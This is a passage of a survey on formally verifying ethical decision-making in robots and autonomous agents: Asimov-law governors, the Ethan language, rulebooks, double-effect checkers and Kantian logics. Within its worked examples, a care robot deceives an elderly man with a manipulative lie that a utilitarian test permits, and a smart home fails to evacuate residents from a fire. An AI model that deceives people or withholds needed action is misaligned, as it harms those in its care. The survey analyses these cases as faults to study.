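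The group ran five experiments in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two NAO robots, one of which stood in for the human. They report one trial of each experiment as representative of several. Four of the experiments repeated Vanderelst and Winfield's tests of Asimov's laws and got the same results. In the rescue, the module had five options: a dangerous object, a safe object and three blocking points. Going to either object or the farthest blocking point would have let the stand-in get too close to danger. Of the other two points, the robot chose the one that was safer for itself. It misjudged the walking times and arrived from the side, but kept replanning and still stopped the stand-in.

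The fifth experiment switched on the two extra rules and reduced the danger thresholds to 1 metre. The two usable blocking points had previously differed in how safe they were for the robot, but with the smaller thresholds both counted as safe. The waiting rule could affect the choice only because of this tie, and it led the robot to choose the point nearer the danger. The robot blocked the stand-in later, but directly in its path.

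### Proving obedience to Asimov's laws

For the proof, Bremner and colleagues isolated the decision module, the Asimov governor that Dennis and Fisher later used to separate verification from validation. They considered the case where a human has given the robot an order. For each pair of tasks and each law, the module received one of three results (first task better, second better or equal) instead of distances. Walking distance and waiting time always favoured one task or the other.

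The properties use P(p) for "the surrounding program has calculated p", and current(t₁) for "t₁ is the task the robot has chosen". The published formulas for the First and Third Laws have some symbols out of place, so these versions follow the explanation given in words:

- First Law: □(B(current(t₁)) → ¬P(human_safer(t₂, t₁)))
- Second Law: □((B(current(t₁)) ∧ P(more_obedient(t₂, t₁))) → P(human_safer(t₁, t₂)))
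- Third Law: □((B(current(t₁)) ∧ P(robot_safer(t₂, t₁))) → (P(human_safer(t₁, t₂)) ∨ P(more_obedient(t₁, t₂))))

The robot never chooses a task if the alternative is safer for the human. It chooses a less obedient task only if that task is safer for the human. It chooses a task that is less safe for itself only if that task is safer for the human or more obedient.

With two tasks, AJPF proved each property in under a minute, in a model of 1,192 states. Each of the three laws has three possible results for a pair of tasks, so two tasks, which form one pair, give 3³ = 27 combinations of results. Three tasks form three pairs and give 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, before counting the tie-breaks. The group stopped the first three-task check after a week. They succeeded only after excluding inconsistent combinations, and each proof then took between 64 and 77 hours and covered 1,708,076 states.

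Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, yet in the rescue the module chose among five. This difference is probably harmless because the module selects a task only if it beats each of the others, so whatever holds for every pair should hold for any number of tasks. However, the checker did not establish this.

The verification is more closely linked to the robot's code than it was in 2015. The group wrote the module with its own Python library for BDI agents, and a translator turns such programs into the structures that AJPF reads, so nobody has to rewrite the rules by hand. But the checker still examines a model of the program, and that model leaves out the Python code that calculates the distances. Every proof would still succeed if that code confused the safe object with the dangerous one.

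### Why the comparisons must be transitive

A comparison is transitive if, whenever a beats b and b beats c, a also beats c. The decision module depends on transitivity because it selects a task only if that task beats all the others. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, there is no such task, and the module selects nothing.

A robot that never chooses a task would satisfy all three properties above, because each begins "if the robot has chosen t₁". Such a robot could still break the First Law, which forbids harm through inaction, if the human is walking into danger. Bremner and colleagues therefore also tried to prove that the module eventually selects one of the tasks. The check quickly failed when they allowed arbitrary comparison results, because some combinations were circular. When they assumed that the comparisons were transitive, the check succeeded after about three days.

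It seems safe to assume that ranking tasks by the human's distance from danger is transitive. If one task leaves the human farther from danger than a second, and the second farther than a third, the first must leave them farther than the third. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that the combined ranking, with its thresholds and successive laws, is also transitive.

This depends on how the designer defines a tie. Imagine a module that ignored any difference of less than half a metre, instead of using a fixed threshold, and had these three tasks:

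| Task | Human's distance from danger | Obedience |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 m | best |
| b | 1.3 m | middle |
| c | 1.6 m | worst |

Tasks a and b tie on human safety, so the module prefers a, which ranks higher on obedience. It prefers b to c for the same reason. But it prefers c to a, because c leaves the human 0.6 metres farther from danger than a does, so it cannot choose a best task. With a fixed threshold of 1.5 metres, only c counts as safe for the human, so the module prefers c to both a and b.

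The module would also have no winner if two tasks were equal on every law and on the tie-break. The proofs in the supplement assume that no two tasks ever have the same distance or time. Bremner and colleagues leave removing that assumption to future work, and suggest monitoring such assumptions while the robot runs.

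## How can an agent rank several ethical principles, and can the ranking be checked?

The NAO robot's decision module ranked three laws that its designers had borrowed as a test case. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster had earlier developed Ethan, a programming language for BDI agents that accepts any list of principles and any ranking of them. They tried it on emergencies for unmanned aircraft.

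Dennis, Fisher and colleagues introduced Ethan in 2013, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They started from certification, the process by which a regulator accepts an aircraft as safe to fly. Earlier work had checked whether an agent obeyed the Rules of the Air, the aviation counterpart of traffic law. But regulators expect a human pilot to break those rules if nothing else will save lives. An agent with the same freedom needs a limit on it, so under Ethan the agent may do something unethical only when no other option is more ethical.

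### When ordinary plans run out

Ethan assumes that an agent's ordinary plans are ethical, because engineers wrote them in advance and can verify them against the Rules of the Air. Ethical reasoning starts only when no plan applies, or when the agent has tried its plans and the problem persists. The agent then does the following:

1. It asks a separate planner for new plans, sending the goal and the list of principles that matter in the situation.
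2. The planner returns some plans, each labelled with the principles it risks violating.
3. The agent compares the labels using its own ranking and carries out the plan that comes out best.
4. If that plan fails, the agent crosses it off and takes the best of the rest.

The planner could make the choice itself if it had the ranking, but Dennis and colleagues preferred to keep the agent's ethics private. Their prototype had no real planner. They wrote the plans and labels for each scenario by hand and assumed the labels were correct.

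### Principles, policies and the order over plans

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, developed the theory further, and Dennis and Fisher repeated its two basic definitions in 2024:

- **Ethical principle.** Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow ¬φ. If φ is "nobody is harmed", then Eφ forbids both harming people and letting them come to harm.
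- **Ethical policy.** A policy is a finite set of principles with an order that covers every pair. For any two principles, either one is worse to violate or both are equally bad to violate.

Every policy also includes an empty principle, which always holds. It ranks lowest in severity, so violating any real principle is worse than violating none.

In the sample policy, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. These principles are too general to determine which actions an aircraft should avoid. Moving ten metres to the left might endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The 2013 paper therefore gives each context, such as taxiing or landing, its own list of entries of the form E(c, φ, i). Here φ is a concrete outcome that counts as a violation in context c, and i is its rank, with higher numbers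 for more serious violations.

The ranks of principles determine an order over plans. Let nᵢ(p) be the number of principles of rank i that plan p violates. Plan p is more ethical than plan q if, for some rank i:

nᵢ(p) < nᵢ(q), and nₖ(p) = nₖ(q) for every rank k > i

The ranks have strict priority, so the agent compares the plans' violation counts rank by rank, starting with the gravest. It prefers the plan with fewer violations at the first rank where the counts differ. If the counts never differ, the plans are equally ethical.

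The definition printed in 2013 needs some correction to match this. Its first clause is meant for plans whose worst violations differ in rank, but apparently because of a misprint, it compares one plan's violations with themselves, so no plan can satisfy it. The error has little effect because the second clause also covers those cases.

In slides from 2023, Dennis restates the rule in a way that can change which plan wins. This version sets aside the violations that two plans share and compares the worst of the rest. If those are equally bad, the plan with fewer violations wins. Suppose that p violates one principle of rank 4 and two of rank 1, while q violates a different principle of rank 4 and one of rank 3. Counting rank by rank favours p, because it has no violations at rank 3, but the 2023 version favours q, because it has two violations in total and p has three. The two versions agree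 on all the aircraft scenarios, but anyone writing a property for a checker would have to decide which one the agent should follow.

### Three emergencies

The group based its scenarios on conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three places to land, and the table shows which principles each would violate.

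| Landing site | People (5) | Critical infrastructure (4) | Objects on the ground (3) | Low-flying rule (2) | Own aircraft (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | – | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| Field with people | violated | – | – | violated | – |
| Empty public road | – | violated | – | violated | – |

The violations have ranks {4, 3, 2, 1} for the field with power lines, {5, 2} for the field with people and {4, 2} for the road. Only the field with people has a violation at rank 5, so the aircraft rules it out. The other two sites each have a violation at rank 4. At rank 3, the field with power lines has a violation and the road has none, so the aircraft lands on the road. Ranks 2 and 1 do not affect the decision.

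In another scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a staff member has strayed onto the ground to the right. The ranks are 4 for hitting a manned aircraft, 3 for hitting a person, 2 for hitting airport hardware and 1 for damaging the agent's own aircraft. Turning left risks {2, 1}, turning right {3, 1} and continuing {4}, so the agent turns left. If it could not turn left, it would turn right, towards the person.

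The program printed for this scenario reverses the ranks, giving 1 to the manned aircraft and 4 to the agent's own. If the agent read those numbers as the text defines them, continuing would violate only a rank-1 principle, so the agent would drive at the manned aircraft. A proof that it followed its policy would still succeed, because the mistake would be in the policy.

In the last scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches the agent head-on in mid-air, and the agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require. The other aircraft keeps coming, so the agent asks for emergency plans. Turning left breaks only the turn-right rule, which has rank 2. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft, which has rank 4. An emergency landing risks that too, along with hitting objects on the ground and breaking the low-flying rule. The agent turns left, but the other aircraft matches the turn,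 so the agent returns to base.

### What the model checker established

Dennis and colleagues checked the mid-air scenario with AJPF. Since AJPF can refer only to an agent's mental states, they made Ethan store extra beliefs about which plans were available, which it had already tried, and which principles each plan would violate. They also added a rule, others_violate(L), which is true when every untried plan violates at least one principle on the list L.

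Let φ₁ be the turn-right rule, φ₂ the low-flying rule, φ₃ not hitting objects on the ground and φ₄ not hitting aircraft. For an agent a, concern(φ) means that its chosen plan violates φ. The verified properties are:

- □(B(a, concern(φ₁)) → B(a, others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄])))
- □(B(a, concern(φ₂)) → B(a, others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄])))
- □(B(a, concern(φ₃)) → B(a, others_violate([φ₃, φ₄])))
- □(B(a, concern(φ₄)) → B(a, others_violate([φ₄])))

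Together, the properties mean that if the chosen plan violates a principle, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. In the model, the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any moment, so the check covered every way the plans might succeed or fail. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer, and the search covered 54 states. Dennis and colleagues called this work preliminary and left open how well it would scale. They also disliked including beliefs in the program solely for use by the checker, since such beliefs could affect how the program runs.

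These four properties are weaker than the order over plans. A faulty agent that has tried turning left might choose the emergency landing instead of returning to base. This is wrong because the landing adds two violations to the one that the plans share. Yet all four formulas hold, since returning to base violates φ₄, which is on every list. Properties of this form cover only the gravest violation, not the others that should break a tie. In the low-fuel case, they would hold even if the agent landed among the power lines when the road was available. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of a similar kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. For example, one could require that the agent never makes the emergency landing before it has tried returning to base.

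The 2016 article extended the checks beyond one set of hand-written plans. According to Dennis and Slavkovik's *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, the group replaced the planner with a component that produced plans with arbitrary labels. AJPF then checked every combination of violations, much as it later checked every combination of predictions for the consequence engine. The result therefore applied to Ethan's selection procedure, whatever plans a planner might offer.

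Another check kept the plans fixed and varied which were available. It added a fourth option to the low-fuel case, an empty field where landing violates nothing. AJPF confirmed that the aircraft landed on the road only if no empty field was available. Dennis and Fisher treat this as a test of whether the principles and their ranking produce the behaviour people want, which makes it close to validation.

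Their 2024 account of this case also shows how much the ranking depends on the labels. It uses the general principles, and the field with power lines and the road tie because each violates only the one against damaging property. With the more detailed labels of 2013, the road ranked clearly higher.

### What the design takes for granted

Ethan's agents choose actions using an ethical policy that someone else supplies. The proofs do not cover whether that policy is right, or even whether the list for a particular context agrees with it. In the sample policy, damaging the aircraft is worse than damaging property, but in the brake-failure scenario, hitting the runway lights is worse than damaging the aircraft. The agent turns left under either ranking, but the difference could change its choice in another emergency.

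The design also assumes that the designer knows every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. Flight phases fit the second assumption well because cruising ends before landing begins.

The assumption with the widest effect is that a plan either violates a principle or does not, with no degrees in between. Hitting one person therefore counts the same as hitting ten, and a remote risk counts the same as a near-certain one. The consequence engine, by contrast, added up the people harmed. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher listed among the field's open problems to what extent ethical features need a measure of severity or uncertainty.

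In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy rank rules and also score how badly each possible outcome breaks each rule, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule can measure how long the car was over the limit. A rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

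### When two contexts overlap

Dennis and colleagues give an example of an agent in two contexts at once. Context c₁ contains E(c₁, φ₁, 1) and E(c₁, φ₂, 2), while c₂ contains E(c₂, φ₁, 1) and E(c₂, φ₃, 2). Suppose c₁ covers movement on the ground and c₂ covers low flight, and an aircraft touching down is in both. Let φ₁ stand for damaging the aircraft, φ₂ for hitting airport hardware and φ₃ for breaking the low-flying rule. φ₁ is the least serious in both contexts, so a plan that violates only φ₁ is best. But neither context ranks both φ₂ and φ₃, so if one plan violates φ₂ and another violates φ₃, the agent has no basis for calling either more ethical.

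φ₂ and φ₃ both have rank 2, but the ranks come from separate lists, so violating one is not necessarily as serious as violating the other. Treating them as equal also leads to different choices than treating them as incomparable. Suppose the plan that violates φ₂ also damages the aircraft. The damage would make that plan worse if the two violations were equally bad, but it does not decide between the plans if the violations are incomparable.

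The properties to verify would also have to change. If the agent picks a plan that violates φ₂ over one that violates φ₃, nobody can prove that the rejected plan is at least as bad. A checker could still establish that no untried plan is more ethical than the chosen one. This check would rule out violating φ₂ when the agent could have violated only φ₁, but it would accept either plan when the choice is between violating φ₂ and violating φ₃.

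Plans can also be incomparable within a single context if the designer compares which values they satisfy instead of how many. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines one order that counts satisfied values at each level, much as Ethan counts violations. It defines another in which a plan wins at a level only if it satisfies every value its rival does and at least one more. Under that order, two plans that each break a different value at the same level are incomparable, whereas Ethan would rank them equally.

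Censi and colleagues see gaps in the ranking as useful. In one of their examples, a car can pass an obstacle by staying in its lane and squeezing by, or by crossing the line and leaving plenty of room. The specification ranks both above getting stuck but does not rank lane-keeping against clearance, so the engineers can decide. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a missing priority never reverses a comparison the ranking has already made, so regulators could fix the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. The engineers fill these gaps before the car drives, but an aircraft that encounters a gap while touching down must still act. Dennis and colleagues left that problem to future work.

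### Strict ranking or weighing?

The usual alternative to strict ranking is a weighted sum of the violations, which can give a different result in the low-fuel case. If each violation is weighted by its rank, the totals are 10 for the power lines, 7 for the people and 6 for the road. Both methods select the road. If the road is unavailable, strict ranking sends the aircraft to the power lines, but the weighted sum sends it to the field with people, because the four lesser violations at the power lines add up to more than the gravest one.

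Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would prevent this. The totals become 15, 18 and 10, which agree with the strict ranking. Each weight is larger than the sum of the lower ones, so lesser violations can never outweigh a greater one. This works because each rank here has only one principle, and a plan either violates it or doesn't. As with the e-puck's weighted sum, no fixed weights can guarantee strict priority once violations vary continuously.

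Strict ranking commits the designer to the view that no number of lesser wrongs outweighs a greater one. For some pairs of wrongs, few people would object to this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for such rankings, using the example of a robot that may not kill someone to fetch coffee. It also notes that many ethical theories give some claims this kind of priority.

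The view is harder to defend when the concerns are closer in importance. Censi and colleagues tested a planner that suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, too close to avoid a collision. When every collision counted alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Under that ranking, no difference in speed could have changed the decision.

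Weighing principles can take such differences into account, but someone has to decide how much of one principle to trade for another. GenEth, a system by Michael and Susan Anderson, learns these trade-offs from ethicists' judgements of example cases. It scores two options on each ethical feature and uses the differences in scores to look up which option to prefer. A small gain in a patient's safety might therefore justify a larger loss of privacy. Dennis and Fisher report that even a fairly simple case study divided the possible combinations of differences into 13 regions. That leaves more room for error than a ranked list, both in writing the rules and in programming them.

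The rulebooks can combine the two methods, using a weighted sum for rules of the same rank and strict priority between ranks. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups, so most trade-offs would be between rules in the same group. The designer can decide for each pair of rules whether violations of one can be weighed against violations of the other. Ethan allows a cruder version, in which two violations of the same rank are worse than one.

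Strict ranking makes decisions easy to explain. Grandi and colleagues point out that when one plan beats another, a single value or set of values always accounts for it. In their example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. The robot's own goals, including prompt delivery, are ranked too. They normally rank below "never be annoying", so the robot asks the person to move. For an urgent delivery they rank above it, so the robot uses the horn, except near the theatre, because "never be dangerous" still ranks above them.

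Grandi and colleagues also showed that the time needed to compare two given plans grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Finding out whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. Ethan does only the easier task, comparing the plans that the planner generates. If the planner doesn't generate a plan for landing in the empty field, the agent will land on the road, even though every property that Dennis and colleagues verified still holds.

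## Can a moral theory be written as rules that a machine can check?

Ethan's designers wrote the agent's principles themselves, context by context. Other researchers have started from theories in moral philosophy, which are meant to cover cases that nobody has listed. To implement such a theory, a programmer must define its every term, including "intend" and "means", which philosophers often leave to judgement. Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, counts this requirement as a strength of formal methods because it exposes hidden assumptions. In one program for a smart home, a hidden assumption ruled out evacuating the residents during a fire.

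### The principle of double effect

The theory in that program was the principle of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its example, bombing a military target may be permissible even if the bomber foresees that civilians will die, but killing the same number of civilians in order to weaken the enemy's resolve is not.

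Martin Mose Bentzen formalized the principle in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016) and applied it to a dilemma from the Bristol group's work. He represented actions, causes, intentions and utilities so that an action is permitted exactly when a certain formula is true, and a program can check whether it is.

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turned this into a software library called HERA, which can judge one situation by several theories. HERA describes a situation as a causal agency model with six parts:

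| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | the actions |
| C | the possible consequences |
| F | the mechanisms, one for each consequence, giving the conditions under which it occurs |
| I | the consequences that the agent intends by each action |
| u | the utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each action or consequence is |
| W | the options open to the agent |

The mechanisms may not form loops, so once the agent picks an option, the program can work out everything that follows.

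HERA also needs a definition of causation. It treats x as a but-for cause of y, written x ⇝ y, if both are true and y would have been false without x. To test this, the program sets x to false, ignores x's own mechanism and recalculates everything that depends on x. An action is then permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. **Act.** The action itself is not bad: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. **No intended harm.** Every intended consequence c has u(c) ≥ 0.
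3. **Intended good.** At least one intended consequence c has u(c) > 0.
4. **Means.** No bad consequence brings about a good one: there are no x and y with x ⇝ y, u(x) < 0 and u(y) > 0.
5. **Balance.** The utilities of the consequences add up to more than zero.

In one of HERA's test cases, a care robot tries to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. The false belief has a utility of −1, but it motivates him to exercise, and his resulting health has a utility of 5. The robot intends only his health, and the total utility is positive, but the lie fails the means condition because he would not have become healthy without the false belief. HERA's utilitarian test allows the lie because it permits whichever option has the highest total utility.

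In another case, the verdict depends on how causation is defined. An overloaded boat is sinking, and the crew can save three people by throwing the heaviest person into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this because the heaviest person would drown anyway if the boat sank, so the crew's act is not a but-for cause of their death. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that throwing the person overboard seems to violate the means condition.

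### The smart home that would not evacuate

Juno reimplements HERA inside a BDI agent so that AJPF can check the result. It adds a set B of background facts, such as whether there is a fire. Juno can also adjust its values to the context, but in the smart-home example it applies a single theory to a single situation. Dennis and Fisher published the example in 2024, partly because Juno's developers could not agree on how to resolve it.

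The house is dark and on fire. The system can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The mechanisms are:

- lights_on := turn_lights_on
- people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight
- people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see
- people_are_safe := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses resources, and people being safe has a utility of 10. Everything else has a utility of 0. The intention listed for turning on the lights is that the lights are on, and the intention listed for the evacuation attempt is that people leave the house. The published model has no mechanism for danger_in_house, but slides by Dennis add one in which a fire causes danger.

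The sensible option is to do both. The lights come on, people can see, they leave, and they are safe. The five conditions give these results:

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Act | holds | neither action has a cost of its own |
| No intended harm | **fails** | lights_on is intended and has utility −1 |
| Intended good | **fails** | the intended consequences have utilities −1 and 0 |
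| Means | **fails** | without the lights, nobody could see, leave or be safe |
| Balance | holds | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Dennis and Fisher blame only the means condition. The two failures that concern intentions come from how the example lists those intentions. When Dennis and Fisher explain their notation, they give "people can see" as an intended consequence of turning on the lights. If the example included that consequence and also listed safety as an intended consequence of the evacuation, only the means condition would fail.

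The table follows the conditions as Dennis and Fisher worded them, but two of their formulas are stricter. One requires every intended consequence to be positive, so a neutral intention would fail. The other forbids a bad consequence from causing anything that is not bad, so the lights would fail simply because they let people see.

The remaining three options fail the balance condition, because turning on the lights alone totals −1, while attempting an evacuation in the dark and doing nothing each total 0. The theory permits none of the four options, so the system does nothing, which is Juno's default in such cases. The utilitarian test uses the same totals and permits only the option of both turning on the lights and evacuating, which totals 9.

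Dennis and Fisher use the example to argue against relying on the people affected by a system to approve its values. Each mechanism and utility looks reasonable by itself, but they think many people would miss the consequence of combining them.

### Does the repair work?

Dennis and Fisher tentatively suggest treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. This adds the mechanism electricity_used := lights_on to the model and moves the value of −1 from lights_on, which becomes neutral, to electricity_used. To test the means condition, the program sets electricity_used to false. Nothing else depends on it, so the lights stay on and people still get out. Electricity use is therefore a side effect, and the total is still 9. The house then evacuates if safety is listed as an intention. Without that correction, evacuation still fails the condition on intended good.

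This solves the problem for the house, but the verdict now depends on whether the modeller treats electricity use as a cause or an effect of the light. A lamp doesn't light up before it uses electricity, so a modeller could reasonably make the current a cause of the light. The means condition would then fail again, even though the facts and utilities are the same.

The same technique can also excuse actions that the principle is meant to forbid. Suppose someone pushes a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people further along the track. A modeller could treat "his body is on the track" as a neutral event with two consequences: the trolley stops, and he dies. If the program sets his death to false, the trolley still stops, so his death is not a means to saving the five, and the means condition allows the push.

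Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the agent's means that it seems the agent must intend them, but it is hard to say which ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged. The repair therefore leaves whoever draws up the model to decide which harms count as intended.

Another possible repair is to limit the means condition to serious harms. The encyclopedia describes the principle as applying to grave harms such as a death, and notes that surgeons may amputate a limb to save a life. On this view, the program went wrong by treating anything with a negative utility as a forbidden means. But someone would have to decide which harms are serious, and the utilities alone are not enough to decide this. HERA gave Mr Smith's false belief a utility of −1, the same as the lights, so a threshold that allowed the lights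 would also allow the lie.

The fault can easily return. Dennis's slides give leaving the house a utility of −1 too, and because leaving is a means to safety, the house could not evacuate even in daylight. The earlier description of Juno in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by raising the utility of leaving to 0 when there is a fire.

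### A different test for means

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) define a means by removing objects instead of events. Their program deletes every statement in its description of the world that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect counts as a means to it.

They tried this on two trolley cases. In both, the trolley is heading for two people. In one case, the agent can switch it to a side track where a third person is standing. In the other, the agent can push a third person into its path. If the program deletes the third person from the switching case, the two people still survive, so the death is a side effect. If it deletes the third person from the pushing case, nothing stops the trolley, so the death is the means of saving the two people. The theorem prover took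 0.49 seconds to confirm that switching passes the means condition and 0.055 seconds to find that pushing fails it.

This test rules out the push that the but-for test allowed, because deleting the man also removes his body from the track. In the smart home, though, the result would depend on how the bad effect is worded. If it is "the lamp uses power", deleting the lamp leaves everyone in the dark, so the power use counts as a means even after Dennis and Fisher's repair. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect". They also omit a condition they consider part of the doctrine, that the agent would prefer not to have to act at all.

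### Kant's universal law

Immanuel Kant based moral judgments on the principle a person acts on, which he called a maxim. His Formula of the Universal Law permits acting only on a maxim that one could, without contradiction, will everyone to follow. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) builds a logic around one reading of this formula, under which a maxim is wrong if the action would stop achieving its purpose once everyone acted that way. Olson aims to reach moral verdicts without first giving the machine a list of moral rules.

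In Olson's logic, a maxim pairs an action with a purpose, and the test has three steps:

1. Turn the maxim into a universal law, under which everyone with that purpose performs the action.
2. Assume that the agent wills both this law and their own maxim.
3. Look for a contradiction. If there is one, the maxim is impermissible.

The contradictions come from a few rules about rational agents. Anyone who acts for a purpose must take the action to be a cause of that purpose. Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite, and whoever wills something also wills whatever follows from it. Finally, an agent must be alive to will anything. Olson works through three cases about an agent named Karli:

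| Karli's maxim | Background facts | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| make a false promise to repay, to get money for travel | someone else wants travel money; a promise brings money only if the other person believes it; people believe such promises only if nobody breaks them | the promise both is and is not a way to get the money |
| murder a rival candidate, to get a job and keep it securely | the murder secures the job only if nobody murders Karli; someone else wants the job | the murder both does and does not secure the job |
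| never help others, to have time for leisure | everyone wants leisure; nobody can live without some help from others | Karli is both alive and not alive |

Because the purpose is part of the maxim, the logic can treat similar actions differently. Cutting someone with a knife to get their job fails, but performing surgery on a willing patient to save their life passes, because the operation would still work if every surgeon did the same.

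The result depends heavily on the background facts, though none of them is a moral rule. Read literally, the last fact about promises means that a single broken promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. Karli's own false promise would be enough, so the contradiction follows from her maxim without the universal law, which is central to Kant's test. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

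The third case also yields an odd duty. In this logic, an act is obligatory for a purpose if not doing it for that same purpose is impermissible. Olson's conclusion, taken literally, is therefore that Karli must help someone in order to have time for leisure, while the intended conclusion is a general duty to help others sometimes.

The verdicts also depend on how someone describes the action. Olson notes that if the murder maxim said only that Karli "destroys a collection of cells", it might pass. Choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement, so the logic reduces the need for human intuition without removing it.

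Permissions are harder to establish than prohibitions. A program can show that a maxim is wrong by finding one contradiction, but showing that the maxim is permissible requires proving that no contradiction exists. No program can do this in every case for Olson's logic, because it includes ordinary first-order logic.

### Kant in a proof assistant

Olson sets out the proofs on paper. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) had already expressed the same formula in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof and can find some proofs itself. Singh's version adds about 100 lines to an existing deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission. A companion tool, Nitpick, found a model in which all the axioms hold, so they do not contradict one another.

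Working with the machine exposed a flaw that Singh had not found discussed in the literature. The formula leads to a contradiction if it covers maxims whose circumstances already contain the action and the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh therefore excluded such maxims.

Isabelle then proved that lying is wrong, assuming that if everyone lied about something, nobody would believe it. It also proved that joking is permissible, because a joke can amuse people who do not believe it. Singh's version passed all eight tests that Singh drew up from moral intuition and Kantian scholarship. An earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the underlying logic passed none. However, Singh had also used the tests to develop the system, which makes its perfect score less impressive.

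Another of Singh's proofs concerns a murderer who comes to the door, hides his intentions and asks where his victim is. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that Kant's formula permits lying to him, because he is deceiving you too. Singh used Isabelle to prove that the lie is permissible. But Singh notes in a code comment that Korsgaard's assumptions were too weak to produce a prohibition and that the proof does not use them. The proof therefore confirms Korsgaard's conclusion without checking her argument.

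Singh's work belongs to a wider effort to check philosophical arguments by computer. Singh cites a 2018 formalisation in Isabelle/HOL of Alan Gewirth's argument for his principle of generic consistency, which requires agents to respect in others the rights they claim for themselves. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes how Arkoudas and colleagues implemented another deontic logic in the theorem prover Athena. AI now helps to write such proofs. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), a study of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, used Anthropic's Claude to develop proofs that were then checked in the proof assistants Isabelle/HOL and Lean 4.

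### From theorems to agents

Singh's theorem that lying is wrong holds within a theory and does not show that any robot will refrain from lying. Before the theory could guide a robot, another program would have to turn each situation into a maxim, which Singh describes as an open problem. The program for a drone that might bomb a weapons factory, for example, would have to recognise that the hospital next door matters.

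Checking compliance with the doctrine of double effect also requires access to the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. Nobody could distinguish the cars by their behaviour or utilities. A checker would need to read their intentions directly, because asking the cars would mean trusting them to answer honestly.

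Juno's intentions are part of its model, and its theory is part of a program that AJPF can search. Dennis and colleagues used this to check a smart home under every combination and sequence of contexts, such as night, noise and fire. The property was:

□(B(fire) → ♦D(evacuate))

Here ♦ means "eventually", and D(evacuate) means that the agent has attempted an evacuation. The formula requires that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. It does not require anyone to get out, so an attempt in the dark would satisfy it even if it failed.

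AJPF proved this for a utilitarian agent and for a Kantian one. The Kantian agent used another of Kant's formulas, which forbids treating anyone merely as a means. It would not switch on a games console to keep the children quiet while a parent watched television, but it would while the parent wrapped the children's presents, because the children would benefit. Since this formula only rules actions out, the agent chose among the remaining actions by their utilitarian totals.

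None of the published proofs covers an agent that follows double effect. By design, every Juno agent either does nothing or performs only actions that its theory permits. The smart home that left its residents in the fire also has this property, so only a check of the specific scenario, such as the fire property, would reveal the fault.

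## Can agents that learn be held to formal obligations?

People wrote the ethical procedures for the agents described so far. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to each situation and is often a neural network.

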